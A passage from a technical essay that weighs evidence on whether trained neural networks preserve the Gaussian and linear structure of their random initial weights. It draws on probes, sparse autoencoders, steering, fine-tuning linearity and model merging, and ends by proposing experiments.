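Outliers may also be useful to the network. Normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. In the example above, the coordinate of 100 shrinks them by 46%. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers use outliers to shrink the other coordinates. Adding learned factors before the normalisation gave a model another way to shrink them, and its largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

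Models work well both with and without outliers, so high kurtosis is weak evidence about how a network encodes concepts. It does show that training a typical transformer with Adam does not preserve the initial distribution across coordinates.

### Why most projections look Gaussian

Low kurtosis is also weak evidence, even when measured over inputs. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to Gaussian if the data vectors have similar lengths and most pairs are nearly perpendicular, although the data themselves can be far from Gaussian.

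For example, suppose an activation vector has 4,096 independent coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every coordinate has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Projecting the vector onto a unit vector u adds up the coordinates with weights uᵢ, and the sum has a kurtosis of 3 − 2·Σuᵢ⁴. For a random direction this is about 2.9985, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and no one could tell the projection from a Gaussian with a sample of practical size.

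The same effect can hide a concept in a layer's activations. Suppose the activations are standard normal in every direction except the one that represents the concept, where half of the inputs are shifted by 3 and the other half by −3. A histogram along that direction has two peaks. A random direction typically overlaps with it by only 1/64, which reduces the shifts to about 0.05 and leaves a histogram that looks Gaussian. A researcher could therefore test thousands of random directions, conclude that the layer is Gaussian, and miss the concept.

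Individual units often resemble random projections because each one sums thousands of inputs. A typical unit should therefore have a bell-shaped histogram before training and, in many networks, after it. To test whether Gaussian structure has survived, researchers need to look along the directions that encode concepts, or at the joint distribution of many units.

### Objectives that favour Gaussian representations

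In some networks, the loss itself pushes representations towards a Gaussian. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a short random code and reconstructs the input from it. Its loss includes a penalty for codes that depart from a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate with mean μ and variance s², the penalty is

(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)/2

which is zero only if μ = 0 and s² = 1. The reconstruction term prevents the penalty from reaching zero for every input, since the codes would then carry no information. But the average penalty also limits how far the codes as a whole can depart from a standard normal. The pressure is the same whatever distribution the initial weights came from.

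Contrastive learning can have a similar effect less directly. It trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of an image and dissimilar vectors to different images, usually after scaling every vector to length 1. Making the vectors of different images dissimilar favours spreading them evenly over a sphere. In 512 dimensions, a single coordinate of an evenly spread vector has a kurtosis of 2.99, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

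Many image generators also use Gaussian latent vectors by design, including those that turn random noise directly into a picture. This matters for the preservation hypothesis because some of the best-known concept directions, such as the one for sunglasses, come from image generators. The latent space in such a model may be Gaussian only because its designers chose it to be, which would not be evidence of whether training stayed near the initial weights.

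## Linear concept directions in untrained and trained networks

Most directions in a trained layer look Gaussian whether or not the layer encodes any concepts. Testing the inheritance claim therefore requires finding the concept directions themselves and checking whether an untrained network already has them. To find them, researchers mainly use linear probes, which learn a direction for one chosen concept from labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders, which search for many directions at once without labels. Both find directions in untrained networks, but mostly of a different kind from those that prompted Millidge's post.

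### What a probe can find in random vectors

An untrained language model assigns a random vector, called an embedding, to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose these vectors have length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Adding the vectors for the seven weekday names gives a direction for the concept "weekday". The inner product of this sum with the vector for "Monday" is about 1, while for an unrelated word it is typically around √7/64, or 0.04. The sum is an almost perfect linear probe for weekdays, although the model has learned nothing. A linear probe with a constant term can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 such vectors.

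The probe fails on words that we left out. If we build it only from Monday to Friday, it responds to "Saturday" no more than to "treaty", because Saturday's random vector is unrelated to the weekday vectors. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this problem called a control task, which trains a probe to predict arbitrary labels assigned to words. If the probe also does well on these labels, its high accuracy on the real concept is weak evidence that the representations encode that concept.

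A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are learned directions, and the fᵢ are their strengths. There are many more directions than dimensions, but almost all the strengths are zero for any given input. Each direction with its strength is called a latent. Training reduces the approximation error while limiting the number of active latents, in the hope that each latent will match one concept.

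### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants:

- Step 0: the model's actual weights before training.
- Fully re-randomised: Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.
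- Re-randomised with trained embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps its trained embedding and output matrices.
- Control: the trained model, but with a fresh Gaussian vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

To score a latent, another language model wrote an explanation of the text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random variants overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. At the smallest sizes, random models scored clearly worse than trained ones, which agrees with a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues for one-layer transformers.

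Heap and colleagues also describe two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers. The table below shows the average over these 16 latents for each variant. Token spread measures how widely a latent's activation is distributed over different tokens, and is zero if the latent activates on only one.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Score | Token spread, layers 0–12 | Token spread, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
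| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The sample is small, but it matches the pattern Heap and colleagues found with 100 latents per SAE. In deeper layers, latents in the trained model respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still respond to only one or a few. For example, a latent in layer 12 of the step-0 model responds to the word "trainers", whether it means sports shoes, simulators or people at a tennis club. A latent in layer 16 of the trained model responds to various numbers in European street addresses.

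Latents that respond to a single token are easy to explain, so a random model can score well without encoding anything abstract. In layers 16 to 28 of this sample, the random models scored higher than the trained one, at about 0.89 against 0.79. The high scores depend on each token having a consistent vector, as it does in every random variant. The control keeps the trained weights in all its layers but scores at chance because its tokens no longer have consistent vectors.

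### How random layers preserve sparse structure

Heap and colleagues explain with a toy model why these token directions survive many random layers. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large collection,

x = Dz + noise

where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

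The result has the same form and the same sparse strengths z, but the directions are now the columns of WD instead of the columns of D. A ReLU distorts this linear structure, though its output is still mostly linear in its pre-activation, and skip connections help carry the embeddings forward.

Heap and colleagues then generated vectors from 512 such directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed them through a random two-layer network. SAEs represented the original vectors much more sparsely than Gaussian vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. Most of this difference disappeared after the random network, because the outputs computed from Gaussian inputs had also become easier to represent sparsely. Random layers may therefore create sparse-looking structure as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

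These results support the claim that initial representations are linear, but count against the claim that they are Gaussian. If activations were exactly Gaussian over inputs, an SAE would have no distinct directions to find. The activations could be written as a sum of directions with independent Gaussian strengths, but any rotation of those strengths would give the same distribution, so no set of directions would fit better than another. An SAE can find the direction for "trainers" only because the strength along it is far from Gaussian, being zero for almost every input. The token directions in an untrained language model are linear, which is why the model's activations over text are not jointly Gaussian.

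### Concepts that no single token reveals

Board games provide a better test because researchers know exactly which concepts a model should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies language models trained on written lists of chess or Othello moves. The models never receive the board, so they have to infer from the moves where the pieces are, such as a knight on f3.

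The researchers trained SAEs on these models and on copies with random weights, then compared them on two measures. Both use the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. Coverage is the score of the latent that best predicts each fact about the board, averaged over all the facts. Reconstruction is the score for recovering the whole board from latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they are active.

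| Measure | SAE, random model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random models' coverage is low, but even that may overstate what they encode. A latent that is always active has an F1 score of 0.40 for any fact that is true in a quarter of positions.

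Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be sparse. Another, simpler difference is that the state of the board depends on how moves interact. For example, a move to f3 puts a knight there, but a later move can take it away. A random network passes on the moves without computing their consequences. Many concepts in language also depend on context in this way, so the board-game result is probably a better guide to them than the high explanation scores of random Pythia models.

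*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests caution about SAE scores even for trained models. It compares normal SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with SAEs that had some of their own weights held at or near their random initial values. The restricted SAEs did about as well as the normal ones on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with known directions, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained 71% of the variance.

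Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs train in the lazy regime. The loss levels off early, while the learned directions are still close to their random starting points. One restricted version required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If they are right, an SAE can reproduce a layer well using directions that come largely from its own initialisation, so its latents are weak evidence about which directions the network uses.

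### What a successful probe shows

Linear probes can also succeed on random networks for concepts that are nonlinear in the input. This is because each unit of a random layer computes a different nonlinear function of the input, and with enough units, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function. This explanation goes back to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht's 2007 work on random features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) conclude that a probe of a sufficiently wide layer can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the concept.

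They therefore measure prediction in both directions. Forward R² is the share of a concept's variance that a linear function of the activations predicts, which is what an ordinary probe measures. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the concepts predicts. For example, suppose one of a layer's 100 coordinates equals the strength of a concept, and the other 99 have the same variance but are unrelated to the concept. Forward R² is then 1, but reverse R² is 0.01.

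In one simulation, training made a network's representation much more linear than it had been at initialisation. The simulation passed two numbers through a fixed random nonlinear map and then through a ReLU network. The untrained network reached a forward R² close to 1 with only about 100 hidden units, but its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. After networks with 1,024 hidden units were trained to output the two numbers, reverse R² rose to 0.78, or to 0.99 with strong weight decay, while forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. Weight decay raises reverse R² because reading a concept from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, which weight decay penalises.

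The random-feature argument is weaker in practice, because real inputs have many dimensions and layers have limited width. Kutluozen and colleagues gave 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles to DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They tried to recover 12 coordinates giving the positions of four people and two animals. The first two rows below use the model's summary vector for the whole image, and the last two use an average over image patches.

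| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Probe correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Tuning the probe's penalty raised the random network's forward R² to 0.66, so the gap in the first row is partly an artefact of the probe. The results for new styles are less easily explained by the probe. For the animals, a probe trained on one style and tested on the other had a correlation of about 0.76 in the trained network, but close to zero or negative in the random network.

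The random network did better on people, who are larger, than on animals (a forward R² of 0.41 against 0.17). Some of this may come directly from the pixels. When a large dark figure moves across a light background, a sum of pixel values weighted by horizontal position changes roughly in proportion to the figure's movement. Its position is therefore partly linear in the input, and random layers can preserve that linear relationship.

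Results on other images were mixed. On photographs of celebrities, the annotated attributes accounted for 28–36% of the greatest possible share of variance in trained models and 7–11% in random ones. But on two standard sets of simple images, dSprites and MPI3D, trained models had a higher forward R² and a lower reverse R² than random ones, partly because the random networks' activations varied along only a few directions. Trained models fell well short of a representation organised around the chosen concepts. Larger versions of DINOv3 predicted positions more accurately, with forward R² rising from 0.855 to 0.914, but positions accounted for less of the variance in their activations, with reverse R² falling from 0.257 to 0.169.

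### When steering starts to work

A probe can read a direction that the network does not use. Steering tests whether the network uses it by adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text and checking whether the text changes as intended. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to checkpoints of Crystal, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

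To find a direction for anger, they paired short descriptions of infuriating situations with descriptions that evoke other emotions. They took the difference between the model's activations for each pair and used the direction along which these differences varied most. They added a vector in this direction to the activations in the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate the anger in the model's replies.

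Steering had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. Fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also gave weaker results. Before the 48% mark, the anger vectors looked like noise. Early in training, the leading direction of the differences explained about as much variance as the next few, and it dominated only later. Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, showed a similar pattern in how well the emotion vectors matched its activations.

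If the emotion directions had been present from initialisation, they should have been visible from the first checkpoints. Crystal could express anger in response to a prompt before steering worked, which suggests that steering didn't fail early on just because the model wrote too poorly to express an emotion. The results still call for caution because every checkpoint was lightly fine-tuned to hold a conversation, and the evaluation relied on a language model's ratings. Crystal's developers also used maximal-update scaling, so the timing might differ under another scaling.

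Steering can also fail for a concept that a model represents. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts in five language models. The more closely a concept's direction lined up with the model's output matrix, the better steering tended to work, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Some concepts were encoded nonlinearly in the activations, and steering by adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept did not work for them.

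### How linear trained representations are

The preservation hypothesis is meant to explain a linear pattern, so exceptions matter too. In their survey of linear representations, Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that networks represent all features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong claim, while the weak claim is well supported but so loose that almost nothing could refute it.

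The best-known counterexamples are circular representations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles in many of their layers. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction captures the order of the days, but linear methods still work in the plane of the circle. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days.

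In random embeddings, Monday is about as far from Tuesday as from Friday, so the ordered circle of days must come from training.

Researchers still disagree about the shape of weekday representations. *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) tests whether the circle is continuous by steering activations between weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. It also uses sentences that combine days with times. If the circle were a continuous scale of time, "late night on Monday" should lie closer to Tuesday than "Monday" alone does. As its title indicates, the paper favours separate spokes over a ring. Weekdays would then be closer to ordinary linear encoding, with a separate direction for each day.

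Other exceptions in the survey are harder to reconcile with linear encoding. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that gated recurrent units, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, can encode a token's position in the length of a vector instead of its direction. For example, the same token might have a vector of length 1 in the first position and 0.1 in the second. Both vectors point the same way, so reading the position requires measuring their length. Transformers can also arrange numbers in a spiral when they do addition, and Llama 3 70B arranges the elements of the periodic table in a spiral.

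Sometimes a representation looks nonlinear only because the researcher chose the wrong concept to probe for. Linear probes on a model trained on Othello moves identified whether a disc was black or white only 62–75% of the time. When the probes were trained to identify whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, so colour has the same structure as the earlier "exactly one of two bits" example.

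### Inherited directions and learned ones

The directions that exist before training come from the input. In language models they mark individual tokens, and in image models they partly capture quantities that are close to linear in the pixels, such as the position of a large figure. Random layers pass these directions on, and a wide random layer adds many nonlinear functions that a probe can combine to detect further concepts if it has enough labelled examples. Training adds directions that different inputs share because they have something in common, such as a position on a game board, an emotion, or an animal's location in scenes drawn in different styles. The preservation hypothesis was meant to explain these added directions.

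The early layers of trained language models still contain many latents that respond to a single token, as untrained models do. This is the most plausible case of inherited linear structure, but these latents could appear even if training ended far from initialisation. A model needs information about the current token to predict the next one, so training would favour directions for individual tokens from almost any starting point.

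## What fine-tuning and model merging show

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* lists several kinds of evidence from editing or combining models. People merge image generators by taking a weighted sum of their parameters, mix the small add-on modules called low-rank adapters, add and subtract the changes that fine-tuning makes, and average checkpoints from a single training run. Most of these models started from a shared network that had already been trained. Merged image generators usually come from the same base model, and an adapter is a change to one particular model.

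### Why fine-tuned models stay near pretrained ones

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific data set. The model's outputs are often roughly right already, so its weights need to change less. In Chizat and colleagues' condition for lazy training, the quantity κ, which must be small, is proportional to the starting error, other things being equal. Fine-tuning also tends to use fewer steps and lower learning rates than pretraining.

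Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change further. It freezes a pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and BA has rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But even a rank-one change can greatly alter a representation, so low rank alone does not make fine-tuning lazy.

If fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights, the model keeps whatever structure it had at the end of pretraining. For a typical transformer trained with Adam, that includes heavy-tailed weight matrices and a few huge activations. Preserving these features during fine-tuning is not evidence about whether the Gaussian structure of the random initial weights survived pretraining.

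Checkpoint averaging requires even less. Suppose the best value of a weight is 5, training starts from 0, and two late checkpoints have the values 4.9 and 5.1. Their average is 5, even though training has moved the weight far from its initial value. Averaging works here because the loss is bowl-shaped around the checkpoints, regardless of where training started.

### When fine-tuning follows the pretrained kernel

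Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning stays in the lazy regime. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters that learned to fill in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. For each task, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, using the NTK at the pretrained weights. With SGD and 64 examples per class, the accuracies included:

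| Task | Fine-tuning | Pretrained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. A kernel can solve a task even if fine-tuning solves it differently, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the fine-tuned models directly. On eight tasks, the linearised model consistently recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries changed by less than 2.0 on average. The researchers chose these two thresholds by hand, and both are generous. If the 2.0 limit refers to relative change, an entry could almost triple and still count as fixed.

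The results depended strongly on the prompt. With a prompt, the model reads, for example, a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the researchers compare its scores for "great" and "terrible", so the task resembles pretraining. Without a prompt, fine-tuning attaches a new classifier to the model. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, the gap without one was as large as 16 points. The kernel did badly on TREC, where the prompt was only a colon.

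Malladi and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning with a prompt becomes lazy as the width grows, if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the prompted task perfectly. This makes the intuition about small starting errors precise, but it assumes that pretraining has already taught the model nearly everything the task requires.

Fine-tuning does not always find a lazy solution, even when a good one exists. On AG News, the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate could have solved the task, but the rate with the best accuracy was larger and led to more complex training.

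### Tests on larger models

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, during LoRA training on financial sentiment. Each kernel's cosine similarity to its pretrained version stayed above 0.99, although its overall size changed. Kernels were much less stable in the image classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained from scratch.

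A cosine similarity of 0.99 still leaves room for some feature learning, because the part of the new kernel perpendicular to the old one can be as large as 14% of the new kernel's size (√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14). Full fine-tuning also trains far more parameters than LoRA and might move the kernel further.

Two other studies measured how accurate the Taylor expansion is. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) took single gradient steps in one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found that the first-order prediction tracked the change in the output for small and moderate steps but failed for very large ones. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, report first-order errors of 2% or less for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, elsewhere in the paper they expand around the embedding of a prompt for the same tasks, so the errors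 may not measure linearity in the weights.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make fine-tuning lazy by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They proved a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearisation, and tested the idea with LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On SST-2, the results at one point in training included:

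| Penalty strength | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap to linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Stronger penalties kept the weights closer to their pretrained values and, up to a strength of 10, reduced accuracy only slightly. A penalty of 1 cut this distance almost fivefold, but the gap to the linearised model grew. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12. So even in fine-tuning, staying close to the pretrained weights does not guarantee that a model behaves like its linearisation.

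### Adding task vectors

A task vector τ is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, so τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained. Adding the task vectors for two tasks to the pretrained weights often gives a model that is better at both, and subtracting a task vector can remove the model's ability to do that task. Millidge counted these results as evidence of linearity.

In a model linearised around its pretrained weights θ₀, adding the vectors for tasks A and B gives

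f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀) + τ_A · ∇f(x; θ₀) + τ_B · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The effects of the two vectors add exactly, whether or not the vectors interfere with each other. Suppose the model has two weights, each task has one input, and both outputs need to rise by 1. If the gradients for the two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), gradient descent finds τ_A = (1, 0) and τ_B = (0, 1). Adding both vectors raises each output by exactly 1, so they do not interfere.

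Suppose instead that the gradient for task B's input is (0.6, 0.8). Fine-tuning on B alone gives τ_B = (0.6, 0.8), which raises B's output by 1 as before, but also raises A's output by 0.6. Similarly, τ_A raises B's output by 0.6, so adding the two vectors raises each output by 1.6. The unwanted 0.6 is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the NTK between the two inputs. In a linearised model, edits therefore do not interfere if the kernel is zero between the inputs of different tasks, or if the unwanted contributions cancel.

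A model does not need to be linear in its parameters for fine-tuning edits to combine, either. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a³ on task A's inputs and b³ on task B's. The model is nonlinear in its parameters, but changing either weight affects only its own task, so the two edits combine without interference.

### Weight disentanglement

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) call this property weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. They studied it in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, by fine-tuning three sizes of its image network on eight tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits.

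To test whether fine-tuning had been lazy, they put the resulting task vectors into the linearised model. Accuracy on single tasks was much lower than in the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning had left the linear regime. The nonlinear part also mattered for combining tasks. Adding all eight task vectors gave these average accuracies:

| Model | Smallest network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no task vectors | 48.4% | 64.4% |
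| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearised model | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Linearised model, fine-tuned as such | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The drop in the third row shows that linearity in the parameters does not explain why task arithmetic works in ordinary models. Task arithmetic does work better, however, when the linearised model is itself fine-tuned. In the smallest network, the combined model then kept 85.4% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

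Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then repeated the experiment from random weights. The smallest network averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks after ordinary training. Adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, almost the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. The linearised version averaged 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after the addition.

The linearised random network is the most informative case for the preservation hypothesis because task arithmetic fails there even though the network is exactly linear in its parameters and all eight task vectors start from the same point. The random networks learned the single tasks less well, which might explain a weak result, but not a fall to the level of an untrained network. Task arithmetic must therefore also need something that comes from pretraining. In the pretrained network, the kernel's eigenfunctions that represented a satellite-image task were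 concentrated on satellite images and were much weaker on photographs of cars. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that edits to a linearised model do not interfere if the model uses distinct features for distinct tasks.

### Which features fine-tuning keeps

Fine-tuning can reuse pretrained features, refine them, or learn new ones. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive which of these happens in a diagonal linear network. In this model, each input coordinate has its own weights in a hidden layer and an output layer, and the products of these weights determine the coordinate's coefficient. After pretraining, they reset the output weights and train the network on a second task until the error is zero. Many sets of coefficients fit the second task, and gradient descent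 converges to the one that minimizes an implicit penalty, which depends on the hidden weights from pretraining.

The scale of the original random weights determines how much pretraining matters. Let c be the sum of the squares of a coordinate's initial weights in the two layers. Suppose both layers start at the same scale and the output weights are reset to zero before fine-tuning. For c = 0.01, the paper's formula then implies that the penalty on a very small coefficient is about 50 times smaller if the coordinate had a coefficient of 1 in pretraining than if pretraining left it unused, so fine-tuning strongly favours the pretrained features. For c = 10, the two penalties differ by only 0.25%.

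With large initial weights, pretraining is lazy: the hidden weights barely change, so they contain almost no information about the pretraining task. The transfer-learning objection to frozen kernels therefore also holds in this model, which theorists can solve exactly.

When the initial weights are small, how fine-tuning uses pretrained features depends on the relative sizes of the hidden and output weights. If the hidden weights start much larger than the output weights, fine-tuning reuses pretrained features with little change. If they start much smaller, it tends to learn a few features regardless of whether pretraining used them. Intermediate settings allow some of both, but Anguita and colleagues proved that no setting gives the full benefit of both.

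They also pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on the new classes. Fine-tuning substantially changed the last layer's representation, reducing the number of dimensions it occupied, but most of the remaining dimensions were ones the pretrained network had used.

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) connect this reuse with linear concept directions. They took relations that language models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that every European place might go with "crab" and every Asian place with "zebra". They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on some of the places and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can get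 Munich right only by using what it learned about the two cities before fine-tuning.

The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but performance on new subjects varied widely between relations. This performance correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the model before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the model's recall of the original facts, the size of the relation and the frequency of its subjects in pretraining text. When a fine-tuned model chose a wrong label, the label often corresponded to an answer that the probe also ranked highly.

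These correlations suggest that fine-tuning builds on linear directions that already exist in the pretrained model. They do not prove that linear encoding causes better generalisation, or show how far fine-tuning moved the representations. The quality of these directions varies between relations, and Merullo and colleagues found a link between that quality and the pretraining data.

### Why networks from different seeds need matching

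Two trained networks are linearly mode-connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, so a network with the average of their weights also has low loss. The copies that Fort and colleagues made after the first few epochs were connected in this way. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network separate much later, after pretraining, which helps explain why people can merge them so easily.

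Merging networks that start from different random seeds has a more basic problem, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the identity function as x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). In one network, the first hidden unit computes ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(−x). In another, the order is reversed. Both networks compute x, but averaging their weights gives both hidden units an incoming weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network always outputs zero. If we swap the second network's hidden units before averaging, the merged network computes x.

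This procedure, called permutation matching, reorders the units in each layer of one network to best fit the other's, then averages the two networks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that networks trained from scratch can also benefit from merging if they are aligned first. But reordering units cannot help if the two networks compute different things, and a commenter on Millidge's post cited evidence that language models can reach unconnected solutions that rely on different mechanisms.

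The need for matching is not evidence against the preservation hypothesis. Two random initialisations are far apart, so networks that stayed near them would also be far apart, and averaging their weights would fail in the same way.

The success of matching is harder to explain under the hypothesis. Suppose two untrained networks each have a layer of 4,096 units with random weight vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A unit in one network and its most similar unit in the other have a cosine similarity of only about √(2 ln 4,096 / 4,096), or 0.06, so units have no close matches before training. If units in two trained networks correspond closely, training must have moved both sets of weights far from their random values and towards features the networks share.

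## Experiments that would confirm or refute the hypothesis

Much of the existing evidence fits more than one explanation of why trained networks have linear concept directions. For example, a bell-shaped histogram can come from preserved initial weights, from a learned covariance, or from projecting onto a random direction. A useful experiment has to measure something for which the explanations predict different results.

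### What each account predicts

| Account | Relative change in representations as width grows | Weight spectrum after training | Activation kurtosis over inputs | Concept directions at step 0 | Effect of a different initial distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure preserved | Shrinks towards zero | Initial bulk, with at most a few spikes | Same as before training | Present, and close to the trained ones | Trained representations inherit any difference that existed at step 0 |
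| Features learned | Levels off above zero | Spikes or a heavy tail | Changes, most of all along concept directions | Absent, except those already linear in the input | Differences mostly fade |
| Gaussian form, learned covariance | Levels off above zero | Initial bulk, after dividing out the covariance | Can change, though units stay Gaussian across the layer | Absent | Weights keep their initial shape under plain SGD, but added training noise erases it |
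| Structure from data and objective | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | Depends on the data | Absent, except those already linear in the input | Same directions, up to rotation, from any start that trains well |

The second and fourth accounts are compatible, because a network can learn features that help it fit its data. To separate them, researchers would train networks from the same initial weights on different data. The spectrum and kurtosis columns are the least decisive, because a spectrum can look unchanged after an update that transforms the output for some inputs, and Adam can create outlier activations regardless of what the network has learned.

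### Swapping the initial distribution

The most discriminating test trains matched networks from different kinds of initial weights and checks whether their trained representations differ in the same way. The networks would share their architecture, data, batch order and overall weight scale. Four starts would cover the main possibilities:

- Gaussian: independent entries from a bell curve.
- Orthogonal: a random rotation multiplied by a constant, which *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) constructs from a Gaussian matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the histogram of entries is practically Gaussian (kurtosis 2.9985), but all the singular values are equal.
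- Heavy-tailed: a few weights or activations are far larger than the rest.
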